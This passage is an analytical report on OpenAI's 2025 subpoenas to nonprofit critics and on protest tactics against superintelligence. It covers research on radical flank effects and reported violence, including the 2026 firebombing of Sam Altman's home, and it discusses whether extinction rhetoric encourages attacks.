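In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Most of them wanted OpenAI to stay under nonprofit control or wanted stricter AI laws, and did not campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, was the closest to the protest movement.

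### Demanding documents from outsiders

A lawyer in a federal civil suit can subpoena documents from people outside the suit without first asking a judge. The rules allow this because outsiders often hold the evidence. The sender must "take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted in a dispute over subpoenas to some of Musk's advisers. According to a 2026 ruling published by FindLaw, a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

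The outsider can also resist more cheaply by sending the other side's lawyers a written objection, normally within 14 days. It then does not have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it to by granting the sender's *motion to compel*.

A company that wants to silence a critic can sue, for example for libel, and threaten the critic with damages. A subpoena, by contrast, accuses nobody, and a company can use one to ask for a critic's files without having any legal claim against the critic. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that subpoenas "don't assign fault or carry penalties", but someone who ignores a subpoena without objecting risks contempt of court. California's special procedure for dismissing suits that attack free speech doesn't help the recipient, because there is no claim to dismiss.

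### What OpenAI wanted to see

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) identified the seven as The Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute. Some were tiny, including The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, and Encode, which had three full-time staff.

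Kwon published the nine requests sent to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them. Five concerned Musk and people close to him, including whether he had helped found Encode, funded it or worked with it against OpenAI. Two of the five also covered the Future of Life Institute and Meta. Another request sought everything about Musk's February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI, or any other bid for the company.

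The other three requests went well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked for documents identifying all of Encode's donors, with the amounts and dates of their donations, and for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance or possible changes to it. It also asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53 is the California law on frontier AI safety, which Encode had worked on and which the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived. The request to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly covered two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

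The subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention SB 53, but it asked for all of the group's funding sources and everything about OpenAI's structure and potential investors. In an interview quoted by Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. OpenAI didn't explicitly ask for such a list, but his description is fair because a demand for every message about the restructuring would have revealed who those people were and what they had said.

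The Midas Project had co-published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and had organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. Complying fully with OpenAI's subpoena would have revealed which former employees had talked.

### Delivery and insurance

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself. Calvin thought the company might have been acting in good faith if it had only asked Encode about Musk, but not when it sent a deputy to his home for his private messages.

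Kwon replied that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field that he was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. It is unclear whether Calvin missed a call or never received one. Delivering papers at someone's home is ordinary, though a uniformed officer at the door is more alarming than a letter. Lawyers sometimes subpoena both an organisation and its staff because people keep work messages on their own phones.

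According to Field, a process server from the Oklahoma firm Smoking Gun Investigations went to Johnston's home while he was away in California. His roommate texted him about the knock on 19 August, and he received the two 15-page subpoenas by email. Some coverage made the case sound more dramatic. Landymore's headline, for example, refers to OpenAI "representatives" going to critics' houses with threats.

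Johnston suffered more from what happened afterwards. Every insurer he approached for coverage against legal costs turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, and he called this another way of constraining speech. No insurer has publicly confirmed his account, which is the only evidence, but it is believable because insurers have an obvious reason to avoid a one-person charity that has just received demands from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The refusals would have harmed him whether or not OpenAI intended or foresaw them.

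### OpenAI's reason and the critics' answer

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's submission to the court, supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He later said that the other groups had also backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

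This explanation had a legal basis. In April 2025, OpenAI countersued Musk over what it called a "harassment campaign", according to Law360. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported on 14 August that a federal judge had let those claims proceed. Proof that Musk had secretly paid charities to attack OpenAI would have helped to show harassment. The timing also fits, since the process server came to Johnston's door five days after the Daily Journal report.

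The critics replied that OpenAI had no good reason to suspect such payments. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Johnston said his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year and had once said that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". He said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. A litigant doesn't have to accept such a denial, but it is a good reason to start with a narrow question.

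Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the nonprofits, criticized the subpoenas in remarks quoted by thezvi. He accepted that the countersuit entitled OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk from outsiders through narrow, well-founded requests, but argued that these requests were neither. Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and three of the other recipients he knew of had filed no brief. He wrote that the recipients were linked by their campaigns against the restructuring.

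Kwon had said much the same about how OpenAI chose the recipients. Both sides therefore agree that groups came to OpenAI's attention by opposing the restructuring. They disagree about whether sharing Musk's position on a public policy question is enough reason to suspect that he funded the group. It seems a weak reason, because many people who work on AI safety objected to the restructuring for their own reasons. In its account of the dispute, OpenAI still accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries, but it names none of the seven groups.

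OpenAI may not have meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. Kwon offered a similar defence of the SB 53 request, saying that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. That is true of lawsuits between large companies, but an outsider to the case has to hire a lawyer before it can negotiate, and the duty to avoid an undue burden applies from the moment the subpoena goes out. Kwon also defended the subpoenas as routine and did not say the lawyers had gone too far, which makes poor supervision a less convincing explanation.

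Criticism also came from inside OpenAI, where Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company could not afford to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story, because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow the bill. The subpoena did not stop Encode from campaigning for the law, although Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

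### What the judges decided

In July 2025 the presiding judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, struck out some of OpenAI's defences and said that the two parties "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025).

The ruling most relevant to the nonprofits came on 29 August, ten days after the visit to Johnston's home. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had blocked further OpenAI discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta and Mark Zuckerberg had in it, holding that those subjects must wait. Field, apparently describing the same decision, quotes the court as reconsidering an earlier permission after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

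Calvin said that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. The judge's quoted words are milder, but they support the critics' complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much. The ruling was narrower than that complaint. It weakened the case for asking Encode about bids for OpenAI, and probably for some of the questions about Meta, but it postponed the subjects it covered rather than ruling them out permanently. It did not decide whether OpenAI could see a charity's donor list or its messages about SB 53.

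It is unclear whether a judge ruled on any of the subpoenas to the nonprofits. Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest, and he adds, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that". Neither man mentions a motion to compel. If OpenAI filed none, that is slight evidence that it did not expect to win one, though litigants often drop a request after an objection because arguing it would cost more than the documents are worth.

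### The protection for a group's internal communications

A nonprofit whose case reached a judge could have relied on the associational privilege, which American courts derive from the First Amendment. The amendment restrains the government, not private companies, but it applies here because a court would be enforcing the company's demand.

The doctrine began with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a state judge ordered the group to produce its membership lists. When it refused, the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. Members whose names had come out earlier had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, so disclosure would probably have driven people away. The state said it needed the lists to find out whether the NAACP had broken a registration law, but the Court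 saw little connection between the lists and that question.

In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied this protection to campaign strategy. Couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage had demanded internal messages from the ban's official sponsors. Under the court's two-stage test, a campaign group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, for instance by exposing them to harassment. The side that wants the documents must then show that they are highly relevant to its case, that its request is no broader than necessary, and that it can't get the information elsewhere. The court limited the protection for internal messages to the core group of people who plan a campaign's strategy.

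Under this test, OpenAI would probably have lost on its request for everything about SB 53. Encode could have pointed to former OpenAI employees who had spoken to it in confidence about the bill, which protects whistleblowers. Some of them would hesitate to do so again if OpenAI could read the messages. OpenAI would then have had to explain why all of the material was highly relevant to a dispute about Musk. Only contact with Musk about the bill had an obvious connection, and the request mentioned that separately. OpenAI could have asked for that alone, and could have demanded it from Musk, who was a party to the case.

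Encode's privilege would not have covered everything. An email from Calvin to a legislator's office is not an internal message among people planning a campaign, so Encode would have had to rely mainly on the ordinary objections about relevance and burden. The privilege would also have been little use against the request about donations from Musk, which concerned one donor with a direct interest in the suit. Thezvi, who is scathing about most of the subpoena, found no fault with that request. The request to identify every donor is more doubtful. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state's attorney general, because the rule was not narrowly tailored. OpenAI would have struggled to show that it needed the names of donors with no connection to Musk.

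### Comparison with the subpoena to Altman

Stop AI's defendants and OpenAI both used lawful procedures to make demands of unwilling outsiders, and both were accused of bad faith. The demands differed most in the burden they placed on the recipient. Sam Altman faced perhaps a day in court, and his company could easily afford his lawyers, while the nonprofits faced a search through years of messages. Calvin told Field that free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that fighting the subpoenas could cost as much as complying with them, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' fees.

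The subpoena to Altman and OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits were fairly similar in relevance. Altman's testimony mattered only if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and the defendants could only guess what he would say beyond his public warnings. The nonprofits' records mattered only if Musk had been working through them, and OpenAI had to guess whether he had. The defendants at least knew that Altman had spoken about the danger. But OpenAI could have settled its question with a narrow request, and its requests about Musk's donations came close to that.

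The ability to resist a subpoena depended on legal rules as well as money. Altman had guards and a reception desk between him and the investigators, and the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati had a security team that held off Musk's process servers, whereas Calvin answered his own front door. Once the papers had arrived, however, the nonprofits were in the easier legal position. Altman had to ask a judge to cancel his subpoena, because a witness summoned to a criminal trial can't refuse by letter. Encode could refuse most of what OpenAI wanted by sending a written objection, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever went to a judge. That protection helps a small group much less if it can't find a free lawyer or doesn't know that it is allowed to refuse.

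## Threats, violence and the effect of disruption on public support

PauseAI and Stop AI have disagreed since 2024 about whether breaking the law wins people over or puts them off. Researchers have studied this question in older movements. Two violent episodes since November 2025 have made it more pressing for campaigners against superintelligence.

### The radical flank effect

A movement's radical flank consists of the groups that demand more than the rest or use harsher tactics. The radical flank effect is the effect these groups have on support for the moderates. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable or make officials keener to deal with the moderates, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do. The American sociologist Herbert Haines popularised the idea in the 1980s through his work on the civil rights movement, which found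 that donations to moderate organisations grew as more militant ones became prominent in the 1960s.

A protest can affect support for different groups and policies in different ways. If Stop AI chains a door shut, people may think worse of Stop AI, better of PauseAI, and no differently about a ban on superintelligence. Any claim that disruption "works" therefore needs to specify which group or policy gains support.

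The word "radical" also covers very different acts. Sitting in front of a closed office is disruptive but hurts nobody. Throwing a firebomb at someone's house is violence, and threatening to do so belongs in the same category because it relies on fear of injury. Stop AI's founders wanted disruption without violence, while PauseAI rejects both.

### Experiments on extreme protest

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, defined as protest that observers see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments compared reactions to milder protests with reactions to more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, by animal rights, anti-Trump, anti-abortion and other campaigners. In all six, people supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported the cause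 itself less. Participants' politics made little difference. The researchers' explanation is that people thought the extreme actions immoral and so felt they had less in common with the protesters.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) examines how a radical group affects support for a separate, moderate one. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change, the researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied the description of the radical group. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The moderates apparently gained support because they looked less extreme by comparison.

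The two papers are compatible, since the first is mostly about the movement that takes the extreme action and the second is about neighbouring groups. In both, participants answered questions soon after reading or watching something, and neither paper followed people through a real campaign. Their answers may poorly predict what they would think a month later or how they would vote.

For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, and to support it more. The change was small, at most a few percentage points. The researchers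 could not randomly assign who heard about the protests, so other events that month, or differences between people who follow the news and people who don't, could explain part of the change.

### Applying the research to AI

None of these studies concerned AI, and results for AI may differ somewhat. Most of the participants in the 2020 experiments already had views on abortion or Donald Trump. Far fewer people have settled views on superintelligence, so news of a chained door may be the first thing they learn about its opponents. That could make a bad impression more damaging, so the campaigners' fear of looking crazy is reasonable.

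A positive effect depends on people being able to tell the two groups apart. Just Stop Oil was a household name in Britain, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. Stop AI and PauseAI are both obscure and their names are easy to confuse, so someone who sees a headline about "AI protesters" may well treat them as one group. PauseAI has kept its distance from Stop AI, as though it considers the negative effect more likely.

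The 2022 paper included violence among the tactics it tested, but it is not evidence that violence helps moderates in this case. The description participants received separated the violent group from the peaceful one. When a man attacked Sam Altman's home in 2026, reporters immediately looked for his connections to the peaceful groups. Goldman wrote about PauseAI and Stop AI as groups facing questions over the attack, which is close to the opposite of benefiting from the contrast.

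### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Kirchner had co-founded Stop AI on a promise of non-violence. According to Morgan, he walked out of a planning meeting in November 2025, apparently frustrated that the group was softening its message about extinction under its new leader, Matthew Hall. He came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the others refused, he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, and the group expelled him.

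Kirchner was due to speak outside the courthouse on the morning of 21 November with Wynd Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter, his co-defendants in the blockade case, but he never appeared. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes the event's press release, in which Kirchner compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to "allowing the murder [of] people I love". The judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he missed a hearing in the trespass case, so the warrant is not evidence that he had threatened anyone.

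OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. An employee told colleagues on internal chat that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. The warning had started with Stop AI, one of whose members had called the police. The next day the group posted that it feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon that he could use against employees" of companies pursuing superintelligence, KQED reported.

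It is hard to judge how serious the danger was. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* reported an alleged threat to shoot and kill OpenAI staff, but members of Stop AI told Morgan that they knew of no specific threats. The assault on Hall is the only violence in these accounts. Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were gone from his house. Kirchner, who was 27, was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman, and no later reports of him have come to light.

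Stop AI did well to report its own co-founder, Kirchner, to the police, which is hard for a tiny group to do, and it did so before anyone at OpenAI was hurt. Its public statement was clumsier. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* pointed out that the statement included the line "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win" on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might come to harm them. PauseAI condemned Kirchner and said it "has no affiliation with him or his organization". PauseAI US was more forthcoming in the same thread. It disclosed that it had organised a protest with him outside OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed, and described its own mission as delivering "a moral message, never a threat".

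People close to Kirchner thought that fear had worn him down. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Kirchner had seemed depressed, guarded and increasingly frantic about AI killing his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, responded by asking activists online to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco's City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of everyone, including the people who work at the AI companies.

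### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors say that shortly before 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old part-time pizzeria worker from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco's Russian Hill district. The bottle set a security gate alight, and security staff put the fire out, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hitting the glass doors with a chair. The U.S. Department of Justice says he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and more incendiary devices. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

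He was also carrying a document called "Your Last Warning". According to the criminal complaint, it advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. KQED (2026) reported that it urged others to join his effort and ended with a letter to Altman. It also contained an admission that he had tried to kill Altman. Federal agents contacted the people on the list but did not conclude that any of them faced a specific threat, which suggests he was calling for attacks on them rather than planning one himself.

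San Francisco prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home with two counts of attempted murder, arson, attempted arson and possessing a destructive device, among other crimes. He faces 19 years to life in prison on those charges. The federal charges are damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said the government could treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to sway public policy or coerce officials.

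Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and has since denied the federal ones too. His public defender, Diamond Ward, does not seem to dispute that he was there. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best" and attributed his conduct to a mental health crisis. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that she described his state that night as acute psychosis. His parents also said that he had recently become unwell. In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which sends a defendant to treatment instead of trial, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now.

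The dispute is therefore mainly about intent. A bottle that burns a gate is weak evidence of a plan to kill, and in May officials had still not said whether Altman was at home. The document is much stronger evidence, unless the jury thinks its author was too ill to form the intention it describes. A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, but it is unclear what happened there.

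Police also wondered whether he had help. In June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the attack, police detained two people over shots fired outside Altman's home, but the district attorney's office had no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

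### Links to the campaign groups

The known link between Moreno-Gama and the organised campaigns is thin. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) reported that he had been a member of PauseAI's chat server on Discord. PauseAI banned him after news of the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Joining a chat server takes much less commitment than joining an organisation, and none of the reported charges implicates a campaign group. But he had evidently come across PauseAI's peaceful alternative, and it did not dissuade him. He had also published online essays calling AI an existential threat and Altman a pathological liar.

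Stop AI responded by posting that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. It made sense to name Kirchner, but Reichstadter was an odder choice. He had blocked doors and gone on hunger strike without hurting anyone, and Morgan describes him as having left amid internal disputes. Stop AI was under suspicion, which gave it an incentive to disown anyone who might look like a liability.

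Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, writing that he hoped it might dissuade the next person from throwing a firebomb at their house. He also referred to an "incendiary" article about him, probably a critical profile in *The New Yorker*, and said that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". But he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", so he was in effect asking people to express the fear more carefully.

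Other threats followed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April behind an employee with a badge. He showed a guard an envelope bearing a senior executive's name and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The visit ended without violence or an arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children over what he said was a theft, a grievance unrelated to fears of human extinction.

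On 6 April, in the month's best-known attack outside San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. A note read "No Data Centers". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed this attack and the one in San Francisco as terrorism but found no link between them and no coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a review of opposition to data centres, found that only a fraction of it involved explicit and credible threats.

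### Whether extinction claims invite violence

After the attack, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Techdirt had made a similar argument about Kirchner months earlier. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone, and that peaceful protest is failing, may see hurting one of them as a small harm by comparison. Most campaigners don't draw that conclusion, but they can't choose who hears them. *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*, by Maese and Ritter, reports a Gallup survey in which 16% of Americans said that violence for a political goal is "sometimes OK". A message that reaches a million Americans therefore reaches about 160,000 people who hold that view, though almost none of them will ever act on it.

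Some statistical evidence also supports a link. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the extremism research network GNET, quotes a study of American adults that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". An association doesn't establish which came first, since people already inclined to approve of violence may also be more fearful. Telling a pollster that violence is acceptable is also very different from preparing an attack.

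Campaigners reply that stating a danger is not incitement, and American law supports them. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone is not advocating anything illegal. The heads of the leading labs have made the same claim, so they would also be at fault if it were too dangerous to repeat.

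The extinction claim also supports violence only if attacking executives would make extinction less likely, which it almost certainly wouldn't. A lab that lost its chief executive would appoint another, its rivals would carry on, and legislators would find it easier to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fear. Even campaigners who fully believe the claim therefore have strong practical reasons to oppose such attacks, besides the fact that they are wrong.

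This reply seems right about the claim itself, but not about every way of putting it. David Krueger called for non-violent action, yet he compared the companies to a gunman. Most people think that a person with a gun to their head may use force, so his comparison justifies more than he wanted. Calling the companies reckless would make the same point without suggesting that their staff are attackers. Short deadlines raise a similar problem. Kaufmyn sincerely believed in a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and it would be dishonest of her to hide that belief. But nobody can support such a date with much confidence, and a frightened listener will take it to mean that there is no time for anything slow.

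The companies' own language may also contribute. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported the view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. Campaigners who tell someone that AI will kill them and companies that tell them nobody can stop it both give that person a reason to despair.

*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that grievances in past conflicts over technology turned violent when people saw a real harm and thought the lawful ways of stopping it were closed. It warns that treating scepticism about AI as a mark of extremism would make violence more likely, though it does not test its theory on data. The warning is timely because, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, American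 officials have been monitoring town halls where residents complain about data centres, under the same heading as a group linked to several murders. If the article is right, PauseAI's marches and ControlAI's meetings with legislators make attacks less likely, because they show that a lawful route exists.

Two cases are too few to show how much the claim that AI could cause human extinction adds to the danger of violence. Moreno-Gama's lawyer and parents describe a psychiatric crisis, and Kirchner's friends describe someone close to one. Either man might have fixed on another cause without this one. The claim probably does raise the risk a little, because unstable people who believe it may think that everyone's life is at stake and that a few identifiable people are responsible. Campaigners therefore have good reason to choose their words carefully and watch their own members, as Stop AI did,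 but not to stop warning people about a risk that many experts take seriously.

### Signs of reach

Stop AI's founders hoped to draw in 3.5% of the population, which would be about 29,000 people in San Francisco alone. About 20 people, most of them from the group, came to the press conference where Kaufmyn announced her sentence. Gazetteer SF judged that Stop AI had struggled to gain support in the city despite growing public outcry over data centres and the risks of AI.

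The campaign has been much better at attracting reporters. Only one outlet went to the press conference before her trial, but her jailing made news as far away as Britain and India. The theatre subpoena and the hunger strikes were also widely reported. The coverage doesn't show that readers agreed with her, and the 2020 experiments suggest that many who learned about the chained doors may have liked the cause less afterwards.

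It is hard to credit the blockades with the movement's political progress. ControlAI's lobbying and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents are both better explanations for the September 2026 bills than a blockade in February 2025. A poll showing majority support for preventing superintelligence now would not show that protest had created that majority, because the 2023 poll that Stop AI cited found one before the group existed.

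Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she wants to win over all of San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators. She is starting with their president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she has known since he sat on the board of the college where she taught. The supervisors can't ban superintelligence worldwide, or even in California, so the most she could probably get from them is a resolution. But a resolution from the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters would be more useful than anything the blockades have produced so far.
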